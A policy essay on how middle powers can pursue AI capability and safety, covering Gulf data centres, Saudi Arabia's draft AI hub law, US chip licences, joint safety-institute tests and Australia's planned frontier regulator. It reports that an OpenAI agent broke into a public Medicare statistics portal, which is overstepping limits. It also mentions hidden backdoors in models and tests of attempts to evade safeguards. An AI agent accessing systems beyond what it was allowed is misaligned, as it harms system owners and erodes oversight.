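The usual objection rests on comparative advantage, the idea that a country should specialise in what it does relatively well and buy the rest. In *Against Comparative Advantage*, a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce replies that a state can partly create such an advantage, and gives Korean steel as an example. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel, because the country lacked iron ore, capital and a large home market. The government backed the steelmaker POSCO anyway, and by 1981 the Bank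 was calling it the most efficient in the world.

The essay's proposal is more modest than its example. It recommends national laboratories that improve on the best open models and provide a fallback when access to American models fails, without competing at the frontier. It argues that free foreign models are not enough because Chinese ones may contain hidden backdoors and American companies will hold back their best work. The fallback is meant for fields such as national security, but a second-best model helps least in those fields because a small difference in capability can be decisive.

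Steel is also an imperfect comparison, because POSCO could buy known technology and improve on it, while an AI laboratory has to chase leaders that are still improving quickly. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI). If that pace continues, a laboratory that starts 14 points behind and improves by 20 points a year would need more than two years to catch up.

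*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues instead that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht also advocates the joint project, and the two positions are compatible if a large coalition can afford a frontier model and most single countries cannot. But adoption also contributes to the race, because a government that buys American AI for its schools, hospitals and ministries increases the revenue that pays for the next frontier model.

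Winter-Levy and co-authors prefer leverage over the supply chain, which they consider useful in almost every scenario. *Against Comparative Advantage* disputes this too, arguing that a country can threaten to withhold a vital part only if it can endure American retaliation, which few middle powers could.

A joint frontier project would have mixed effects on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and in their model one shared laboratory would be safer than ten separate ones at the same level. But no middle-power team is at that level now. A well-funded coalition could become a close competitor to the leading developers, which none of its members is today. Its founders would need to agree on enforceable safety duties before it caught up.

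## Does risky development move to countries with lighter rules?

A government that imposes binding safety duties may lose developers to a country without them. The risk would remain, and the government would have less power over it. No AI developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, its training or its services to escape a safety rule. But this is weak evidence that safety rules don't drive developers away, because few have been enforceable for long. The Gulf is a good place to look for early signs of such moves, since the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia place few duties on developers and plan some of the largest data centres outside the United States.

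### Three kinds of move

A company can move its headquarters, its model training, or its inference (running finished models for users). Different laws apply to each.

Some laws apply to a developer wherever it trains its models. California's law on frontier models, for example, places its duties on the company that trains the model, so a Californian company would gain little by renting a data centre abroad. It might gain more by moving the whole company, but it would have to relocate its researchers and might unsettle its investors.

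Other laws apply to developers that serve a market, even if they are based elsewhere. The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and South Korea's Act also applies to foreign providers. If Mistral moved its head office to Abu Dhabi and trained its next model there, EU rules would still require the same documents and tests as soon as it offered the model in France. Mistral could avoid those requirements only by giving up its European customers.

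The laws that apply because of a data centre's location mostly concern buildings, electricity, security and personal data. In Saudi Arabia, for example, the communications regulator oversees data centres and cloud computing, while the cybersecurity authority sets controls for AI systems in the organisations it regulates, according to CMS. Neither regulator's role includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Copyright also depends largely on where the copying takes place, which gives developers a reason to train in Japan or Singapore.

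Rules that apply when a model is released in a market don't cover what happens before then. A company could train a dangerous model in a lightly regulated country and use it only internally, or sell it only where no duties apply. A developer with no office or revenue in Europe could publish open weights that Europeans download, and the EU would struggle to collect a fine. Moving the training is therefore the bigger concern. Moving only the inference creates a different problem, because the model's parameters must be stored in the host country, where thieves or the host government may be able to get them.

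### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The plans build on an agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips. According to the partners' joint announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply the chips, and Cisco will provide network security. Japan's SoftBank is the sixth partner. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cost at $30 billion.

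None of Stargate UAE's computing power was running in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

| Stage | Power | H100 equivalents | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on 23 November 2026 | 0 | 0 | – |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 | December 2026 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 2.02 million | January 2028 |

Epoch AI estimated the first date partly from progress at a similar site in the emirate of Ajman, because its latest satellite image was a year old. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete, though a finished building may still lack working chips.

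The partners' public plans are to run trained models for users. In their joint announcement, they promise "low latency inferencing", or quick answers for nearby users. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the Emirates will make ChatGPT available nationwide and that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Neither document mentions or rules out training frontier models in Abu Dhabi.

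The hardware would be powerful enough for training. By Epoch AI's figures, the first two buildings could perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that speed, the rate assumed earlier for South Korea's chips, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (0.4 × 5 × 10^20) ≈ 5 × 10^5 seconds,

or about six days. A training run of one week could therefore pass the Californian and South Korean thresholds. It would take the chips away from paying customers, which is a commercial reason not to do it, but no Emirati AI law would require OpenAI to announce the change or test the resulting model.

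### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed letting data centres on its territory operate under foreign law. The idea comes from the "data embassy", a data centre in one country that operates under another's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi communications regulator published its draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and consulted on it for a month. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) describe the draft's three types of hub.

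| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | A foreign government | A company that Saudi Arabia approves | A Saudi-registered provider |
| Holds | That government's data and services | The company's data and services | Customers' data and software |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | The law of the foreign state that signs the agreement | For customers' content, the law of their home state |
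| Main overseer | The foreign government | The foreign state, which must make the company comply | The home state's courts and authorities |

According to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), Saudi officials could enter a private hub only in an emergency such as a fire. The same would apply to an extended hub unless the parties agreed otherwise. In a virtual hub, a foreign court could order the provider to hand over or preserve a customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce its final orders. This power covers data, so a foreign AI regulator that wanted to enter the building and question engineers would probably still need Saudi cooperation.

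A Saudi authority chosen by the cabinet would keep a register of hubs and check that they met international standards for security, privacy and lawful conduct. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* names the communications regulator and SDAIA as candidates for this role. The authority's checks would not include testing AI models, since the draft law does not regulate them.

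Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law could make it harder to escape strict rules elsewhere. Nils Rauer, a German lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, suggests that the EU's AI Act could apply inside a hub without complicated procedures. This may be optimistic, because a hub would not change which models the Act covers. A European company that trained a model in Riyadh and never offered it in the EU might have no obligations under the Act.

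A virtual hub's provider can choose only the law of a state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, but a developer might get around this by setting up a subsidiary in a country without AI rules and making it the customer. The Saudi authority would have to approve the state concerned, so it could block this, but it would have little reason to if its aim was to attract business.

Foreign developers would also have limited assurance that their arrangements would last. The Saudi cabinet could end any arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down, and customers of a virtual hub might then have only 120 days to move out.

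None of this is in force. CMS still lists the law as a draft, and there was no report of its enactment by early December 2026. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders had expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. That reason to pass the law quickly may have disappeared in May 2025, when the draft was still out for consultation and Nvidia announced a deal to send a first 18,000 chips to a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

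### The search for a developer that moved

Stargate UAE is not a case of OpenAI escaping a binding American safety law for frontier models, because the United States had none when the partners announced the project. OpenAI also remains an American company and must still follow the EU's rules for the models it offers there.

Motif may leave South Korea, but it would be seeking money and chips rather than lighter rules. The planned Emirati investment in a French AI campus is weak evidence either way, because the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to developers, not data centres.

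These cases are too few, and binding rules too new, to show whether risky development moves to countries with lighter rules. A company that moved to avoid a rule would probably give another reason in public, and it could keep a decision to train abroad secret for months. The evidence would be clearer if a developer had equally good access to power and chips in two countries and chose the one with weaker safety duties soon after the other began enforcing stricter ones.

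Companies can avoid a rule more easily by keeping a product out of the strict market, or launching it there later, than by moving development. Lawmakers can also soften a law because they worry about domestic developers, even if none of them leave, as happened in the EU in 2023.

### Energy, money and missiles

The Gulf states advertise attractions other than light rules. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have both promoted themselves as reliable sources of land and abundant energy. The head of DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, says he is investing in the kingdom because of its energy, connectivity and geography (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026)). In Silicon Valley, the Saudi technology minister promoted computing capacity, capital and access to customers (Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing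 capacity, capital, market access* (2026)). Countries seeking investment may prefer not to advertise weak safety rules, so their silence on the subject proves little, but data centres do need land and energy. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the Emirates' present demand.

Capital may matter as much as light rules in deciding where developers build. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with state investors and energy companies in Abu Dhabi, while funds in the region discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that needs this much money has a reason to build in the investor's country, whatever that country's AI rules are.

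The role of permits is harder to judge. Builders in Abu Dhabi cleared land in June 2025 and finished two buildings about 18 months later, which suggests few administrative delays. But the similar project in Ajman ran more than a year late. Saudi Arabia still has to build most of its planned computing capacity. It plans more than 14 gigawatts, over 30 times the roughly 440 megawatts that *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) gives for 2025. Fast building permits are also separate from light AI rules, because a government can offer them and still require safety tests.

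Light AI rules are too common to explain why companies choose the Gulf in particular. India has no AI law either, and most middle powers rely mainly on guidance. The Gulf also has a serious disadvantage, the risk of attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the Emirates to finish the first phase with extra protection and to spread the rest of the campus across the country, partly underground. G42 says work is going as planned. Buried and scattered sites would be safer from missiles, but outsiders such as Epoch AI, which relies on satellite images, would find it harder to tell what was being built.

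### American chip licences as a substitute regulator

The strictest outside control on Gulf data centres is US export licensing. The most advanced AI chips are American designs, and US officials can require a licence before anyone exports them. They can attach conditions to the licence and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks those conditions. This works a little like a safety permit, although the regulator is in another country and the buyer's citizens have no say in it.

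The known terms mostly concern alliances, investment and security. Reuters reports that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the Emirates would pay for American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as their own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved advanced chips for both G42 and HUMAIN on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

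Such conditions address the diversion of chips, or of access to them, to buyers the United States wants to exclude, such as a Chinese laboratory. They also address theft of the technology. Both dangers matter for safety, because someone who steals a frontier model's parameters can remove its safeguards.

The United States will keep this influence while the Gulf needs more chips, though it has less influence over chips it has already approved for export. Export agreements reportedly allow G42, Oracle or both to obtain 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If each chip ran at the speed given earlier for a B200, the first two buildings would need about 110,000, slightly more than a year's supply. All of Stargate UAE would have eight times the computing power of those two buildings, so its owners will depend on American approval for years.

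The published terms do not require a developer to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, to limit misuse by its customers, or to show that people can control it. G42 could keep every chip away from China, guard its buildings well and still train a dangerous model. US officials could add such duties to later licences, at least for the largest training runs. But they would have their own conflict of interest, because the buyer's money also pays for American data centres.

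## What middle powers can do together for safety

Few middle powers acting alone could make frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Together they already take part in a network of testing institutes, a reporting scheme for developers and a series of summits, all voluntary. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers other than Britain increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them do so.

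### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" but describes the work fairly, because the members measure models and do not regulate them.

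In the first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made up facts that were not in the text it had to use. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore led the second test, in early 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards were uneven across languages. The automated judges that graded the answers were also uneven, so people still had to check them.

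The third test, in July 2025, concerned AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, because an agent's score depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose an agent succeeds in a fifth of its attempts at a task. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

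1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

One institute could report a 20 percent success rate and another 89 percent for the same agent and task. Governments cannot agree on a common safety limit until they settle the details of their testing methods.

Joint testing has not given the members any power over developers. The first two tests used open-weight models, so the institutes needed no permission. Testing closed models still requires the developer's goodwill and, as the June cut-off showed, Washington's. There is no public record of a government delaying a model because of a joint test.

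Other governments want to learn from the British institute, the strongest of the institutes. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries had shown interest after it found that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised guidance on testing for the network's July meeting. The institute published a paper on evaluation practice that summer.

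### The Hiroshima reports and the New Delhi declaration

The G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. The code, part of the Hiroshima Process, lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release, protecting them against theft and publishing their limits. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has run a scheme in which companies report how they follow the code. The first 13 companies to pledge reports included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Japan's SoftBank and Preferred Networks, but not Mistral. The OECD publishes the reports but does not check whether they are true.

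The scheme would matter more if governments attached legal duties to it. Anthropic has asked Japan to accept these reports under the country's planned amendment. If Japan does, a developer could write one report for several countries, and Japanese officials could penalise the developer for withholding details.

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 attracted far more governments. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, among them the United States and China. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. The New Delhi declaration supports secure and trustworthy AI and proposes a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and good practice, but it does not require signatories to test models or stop dangerous ones. Much of the rest concerns access to AI, skills,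 science and economic growth.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. His government could sign the declaration because it required so little. Several developers, including India's Sarvam, also made voluntary promises in New Delhi. One promise, to improve the testing of models in more languages, addresses a weakness the joint tests had found, but nobody can enforce it.

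### Shared computing and a joint model

Brookings proposes an approach it calls "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers pool whatever requires scale and keep national control over the rest. They would share large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets, and each country's companies would build their own products on the results. Members would gain access in proportion to the money, technology, energy or data they contributed. Major decisions would require a large majority, so no single member could block them.

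Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X had a standards association with little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. The lesson for AI is to start with one funded project, and Brookings suggests Noetra, a Japanese developer of AI models for robots.

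This plan depends mainly on money and chips. Europe has capital and a large market, Japan has robotics and factory data, and South Korea makes memory chips. But Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. The coalition would also train its models on American processors. Washington could respond to the plan by attaching conditions to chip licences, restricting cloud contracts or imposing tariffs on semiconductors.

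US officials may object to the coalition itself. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning signatories that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a joint project between Japan and Germany. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

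The proposal's main aim is independence, and a joint frontier model would add a competitor to the race. Sharing only the testing would be much cheaper. Running 1,000 chips all year (8.76 million chip hours) would cost about $22 million to $26 million at the prices India's ministry quotes for computing abroad, which the institutes could afford. Skilled staff and access to unreleased models are harder to get. If governments do build a larger shared computing centre, they can refuse its chips to any developer that won't submit to a joint test, without needing America's consent.

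### Tests as a condition of sale

A government can also refuse to let a developer sell a model until someone independent has tested it. The leverage here is the developer's profit in that market. Let *C* be the cost to the developer of passing the test, including any delay, and let *M* be its profit from one country. A developer interested only in money will accept the test if

*C* < *M*.

If *n* countries accept the same test result, the condition becomes

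*C* < *M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ.

Suppose a developer must pay $30 million for the test and earns $10 million in profit from each of four countries. No country could impose the test alone, but the four could together, because the developer would lose $40 million by leaving them all. If each country required its own test, the total cost would be $120 million and the developer would leave all four. Accepting one another's test results therefore matters as much as the number of members. The institutes' work on common methods is a first step towards mutual acceptance.

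The EU has the largest market of any middle power and already has binding rules. Smaller rich countries also have some leverage. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that AI companies are betting on future growth in such markets, and that a company could dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a whole bloc. Japan and the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN took a small step in November 2026 with a joint statement on preserving a choice of technology suppliers.

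Public contracts give governments a narrower form of the same leverage. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and to let one another's suppliers compete. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for Britain and Canada to combine expertise, resources and standards. Neither proposal is mainly about safety, but governments could easily require a safety test in a joint contract.

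A condition of sale does not apply to a developer that gives its weights away or uses a model only internally. Imposing one also risks American retaliation. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) mentions a US Embassy warning about rules that burden American firms, and an executive order from President Trump against the "overseas extortion" of technology companies. A coalition would have to be willing to accept some retaliation.

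### Australia's turn to binding rules

Australia has no national developer comparable to Mistral or LG, but until 2026 its AI policy resembled Singapore's. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists voluntary principles, a voluntary safety standard and official guidance. In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails. That year the government also dropped its plans for a dedicated AI act, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

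Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, announcing national AI standards and a new Office of AI in his department, with legislation to follow early in 2027 (Sinha and Maguire, 2026, *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*). An OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, so the breach cannot have prompted the July decision. It did influence the plan's contents. By late September the proposals included a possible duty to report security breaches (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia steps up response to AI*).

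The breach did little direct harm. The portal was public-facing, and the information the agent took has since been published. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI broke any Australian law. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the three-month delay, and the company apologised for the breach and its slow response.

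On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every frontier company operating in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also have to make continuing disclosures about their safety frameworks. The country's AI Safety Institute would test the models, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks. Few other middle powers plan to back their testers with such penalties.

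The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One was to consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

None of this is law yet. The government has not set the penalties, and it has agreed only to consider the new offence. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled testers would come from.

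These duties would apply to the most advanced models, so they would fall almost entirely on foreign companies. That makes them politically easier to impose in Australia than similar duties would be in France. Australia has also ruled out a training-data exception, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, and again there was no large domestic developer to object. This could change, because Albanese wants more companies to develop AI in Australia. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) also notes that a committee due to report on 30 November had to study how the country could build sovereign AI.

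### Supply chains and a treaty

Middle powers control several products that American AI companies cannot easily replace. European companies make lithography machines and the optics inside them, Japan supplies semiconductor materials, and South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In principle these countries could refuse to sell to a developer that skipped safety tests. They would need to act together, because where substitutes exist, a single supplier that kept selling could undo the boycott.

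The countries with this leverage have strong reasons not to use it. Their own companies would lose large sales, and Washington could restrict the suppliers in return, because US export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, though it thinks mutual dependence should encourage restraint on all sides. A threat to cut off memory chips would also be far out of proportion to a missing test report, and might be credible only in an emergency.

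A treaty could use whatever leverage its members have, and proposals differ greatly in ambition. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes a paper by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, as an honest account of what it would take to restrain the superpowers. He says middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, even an ally's. He thinks this is politically impossible because members would have no safe way to back down and each would gain by abandoning the others.

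Middle powers could sign a modest treaty that binds only its members. They could promise to tell one another about serious incidents, accept one another's test results, and test their own developers' open-weight models before release, all of which they already have the power to do. The treaty would cover the models these governments pay for, and other countries could join it later, but it would not restrain OpenAI or DeepSeek. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, similarly recommends agreements on new global threats and networks of willing countries.

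Britain hopes to go further through its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he would use the presidency to seek global AI rules, which Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). In the same speech Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, which Britain could put at risk by pressing too hard for rules. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the plan for global guardrails but warns that it needs both the United States and China.

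### Leicht's case against influence from abroad

Anton Leicht, who wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, thinks most attempts to influence American developers through middle powers are a mistake. His first reason is that middle powers lack the power to do it. If an EU duty became truly burdensome, he expects the developer would enlist the US government to get around the duty. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice well made, but doubts that the resulting transparency adds much to what California's law already provides.

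Leicht also thinks the opportunity has passed. The EU's data protection law spread abroad partly because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention. AI is now too prominent for that, and he does not expect even a Democratic administration to welcome foreign rules for American companies.

Leicht thinks trying anyway has drawbacks. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, safety advocates lose influence if they appear willing to give up their country's bargaining power for the world's benefit. He would rather they strengthen defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, protect workers' incomes, and prevent wars that could break out if the technology spreads unevenly.

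Events since the summer support part of this. The Lowy Institute reports that in November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax would weaken any country that hoped to use building permits as leverage. But the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models in August, on schedule, and most of the leading American developers have signed its code.

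Many useful duties do not require a developer to change how it builds a model, and this is the best reply to Leicht. The Medicare breach is a good example. California's law requires reports to Californian officials, but it does not entitle Australia to be told about an attack on its own systems. An Australian duty to report within days would have cut short the three-month silence at very little cost to OpenAI. A company is unlikely to leave a rich market, or ask a president for help, over such a cheap duty.

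Leicht argues that when a vital market's stricter rules require changes to a model, they in effect regulate development, whatever their legal classification. The disagreement is therefore about how burdensome a duty can become before the developer or the US government resists. Requiring incident reports probably wouldn't provoke resistance, but delaying a frontier release by months probably would. The first burdensome order from the EU's AI Office to an American developer would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

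He also concedes that middle powers might influence AI development again if they grew strong enough by pursuing their own interests, which bears directly on national developers.

### Whether a national developer makes a better partner

A government with its own developer may have more to offer when it cooperates with others. Its officials can learn how companies train models and what a safety test costs them. It can also offer to restrain that developer if other governments restrain theirs. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Britain could use its state-backed AI companies as geopolitical leverage.

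The danger is that the government will press for weak rules to protect its investment. The records of eight governments partly support both views.

| Government | National developer | Shared safety work | Binding duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Network founder, hosted 2025 summit | Resisted them in 2023, now under the EU's |
| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Network founder, hosted 2024 summit | In force, but probably above its own models |
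| Japan | SB Intuitions, Noetra and others | Network founder, began the Hiroshima Process | In outline |
| India | Sarvam, BharatGen and others | Hosted 2026 summit | None, consultation delayed |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Network founder, led joint tests | None |
| UAE | TII, MBZUAI, G42 | Not a network founder | None |
| Britain | None on this scale | Coordinates the network | Its institute relies on goodwill |
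| Australia | None on this scale | Network founder | Announced in November 2026 |

A country does not seem to need its own strong developer to build safety expertise. Britain built the leading institute without one, and officials could recruit experienced staff because Google DeepMind is based in London. Singapore, which adapts other countries' models, led joint tests and brought American and Chinese developers together for its Consensus. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* counts safety skills among the assets that Britain can turn into leverage.

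The evidence on binding rules is more worrying. France resisted a shared rule partly to protect its national developer, and the duties that South Korea has passed and Japan is planning would probably exempt most of their own models. These governments seem more willing to accept duties that fall on foreign developers, as does Australia, which has no large developer to protect. Countries without a large developer do not always adopt strict rules, however. Australia abandoned an AI act in 2025, and Britain's institute still cannot require developers to hand over a model.

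A national developer can sometimes support AI rules. A company that must follow a rule at home has a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by it too, and SB Intuitions wanted this in Japan. That could make its government more determined to work with other middle powers on setting conditions of sale.

Owning a developer has not kept governments out of joint testing or summits, where they risk little. Ownership becomes a problem when a common rule would delay or restrict a model they have paid for. Middle powers could reduce this problem by testing one another's models, as the network did when Singapore led a test that included Mistral Large. The testers would then have no financial stake in the model, as when Singaporeans test Mistral's models or the French test SEA-LION. Each government would still have to let the other's institute see a model before its release, and act on a bad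 result.
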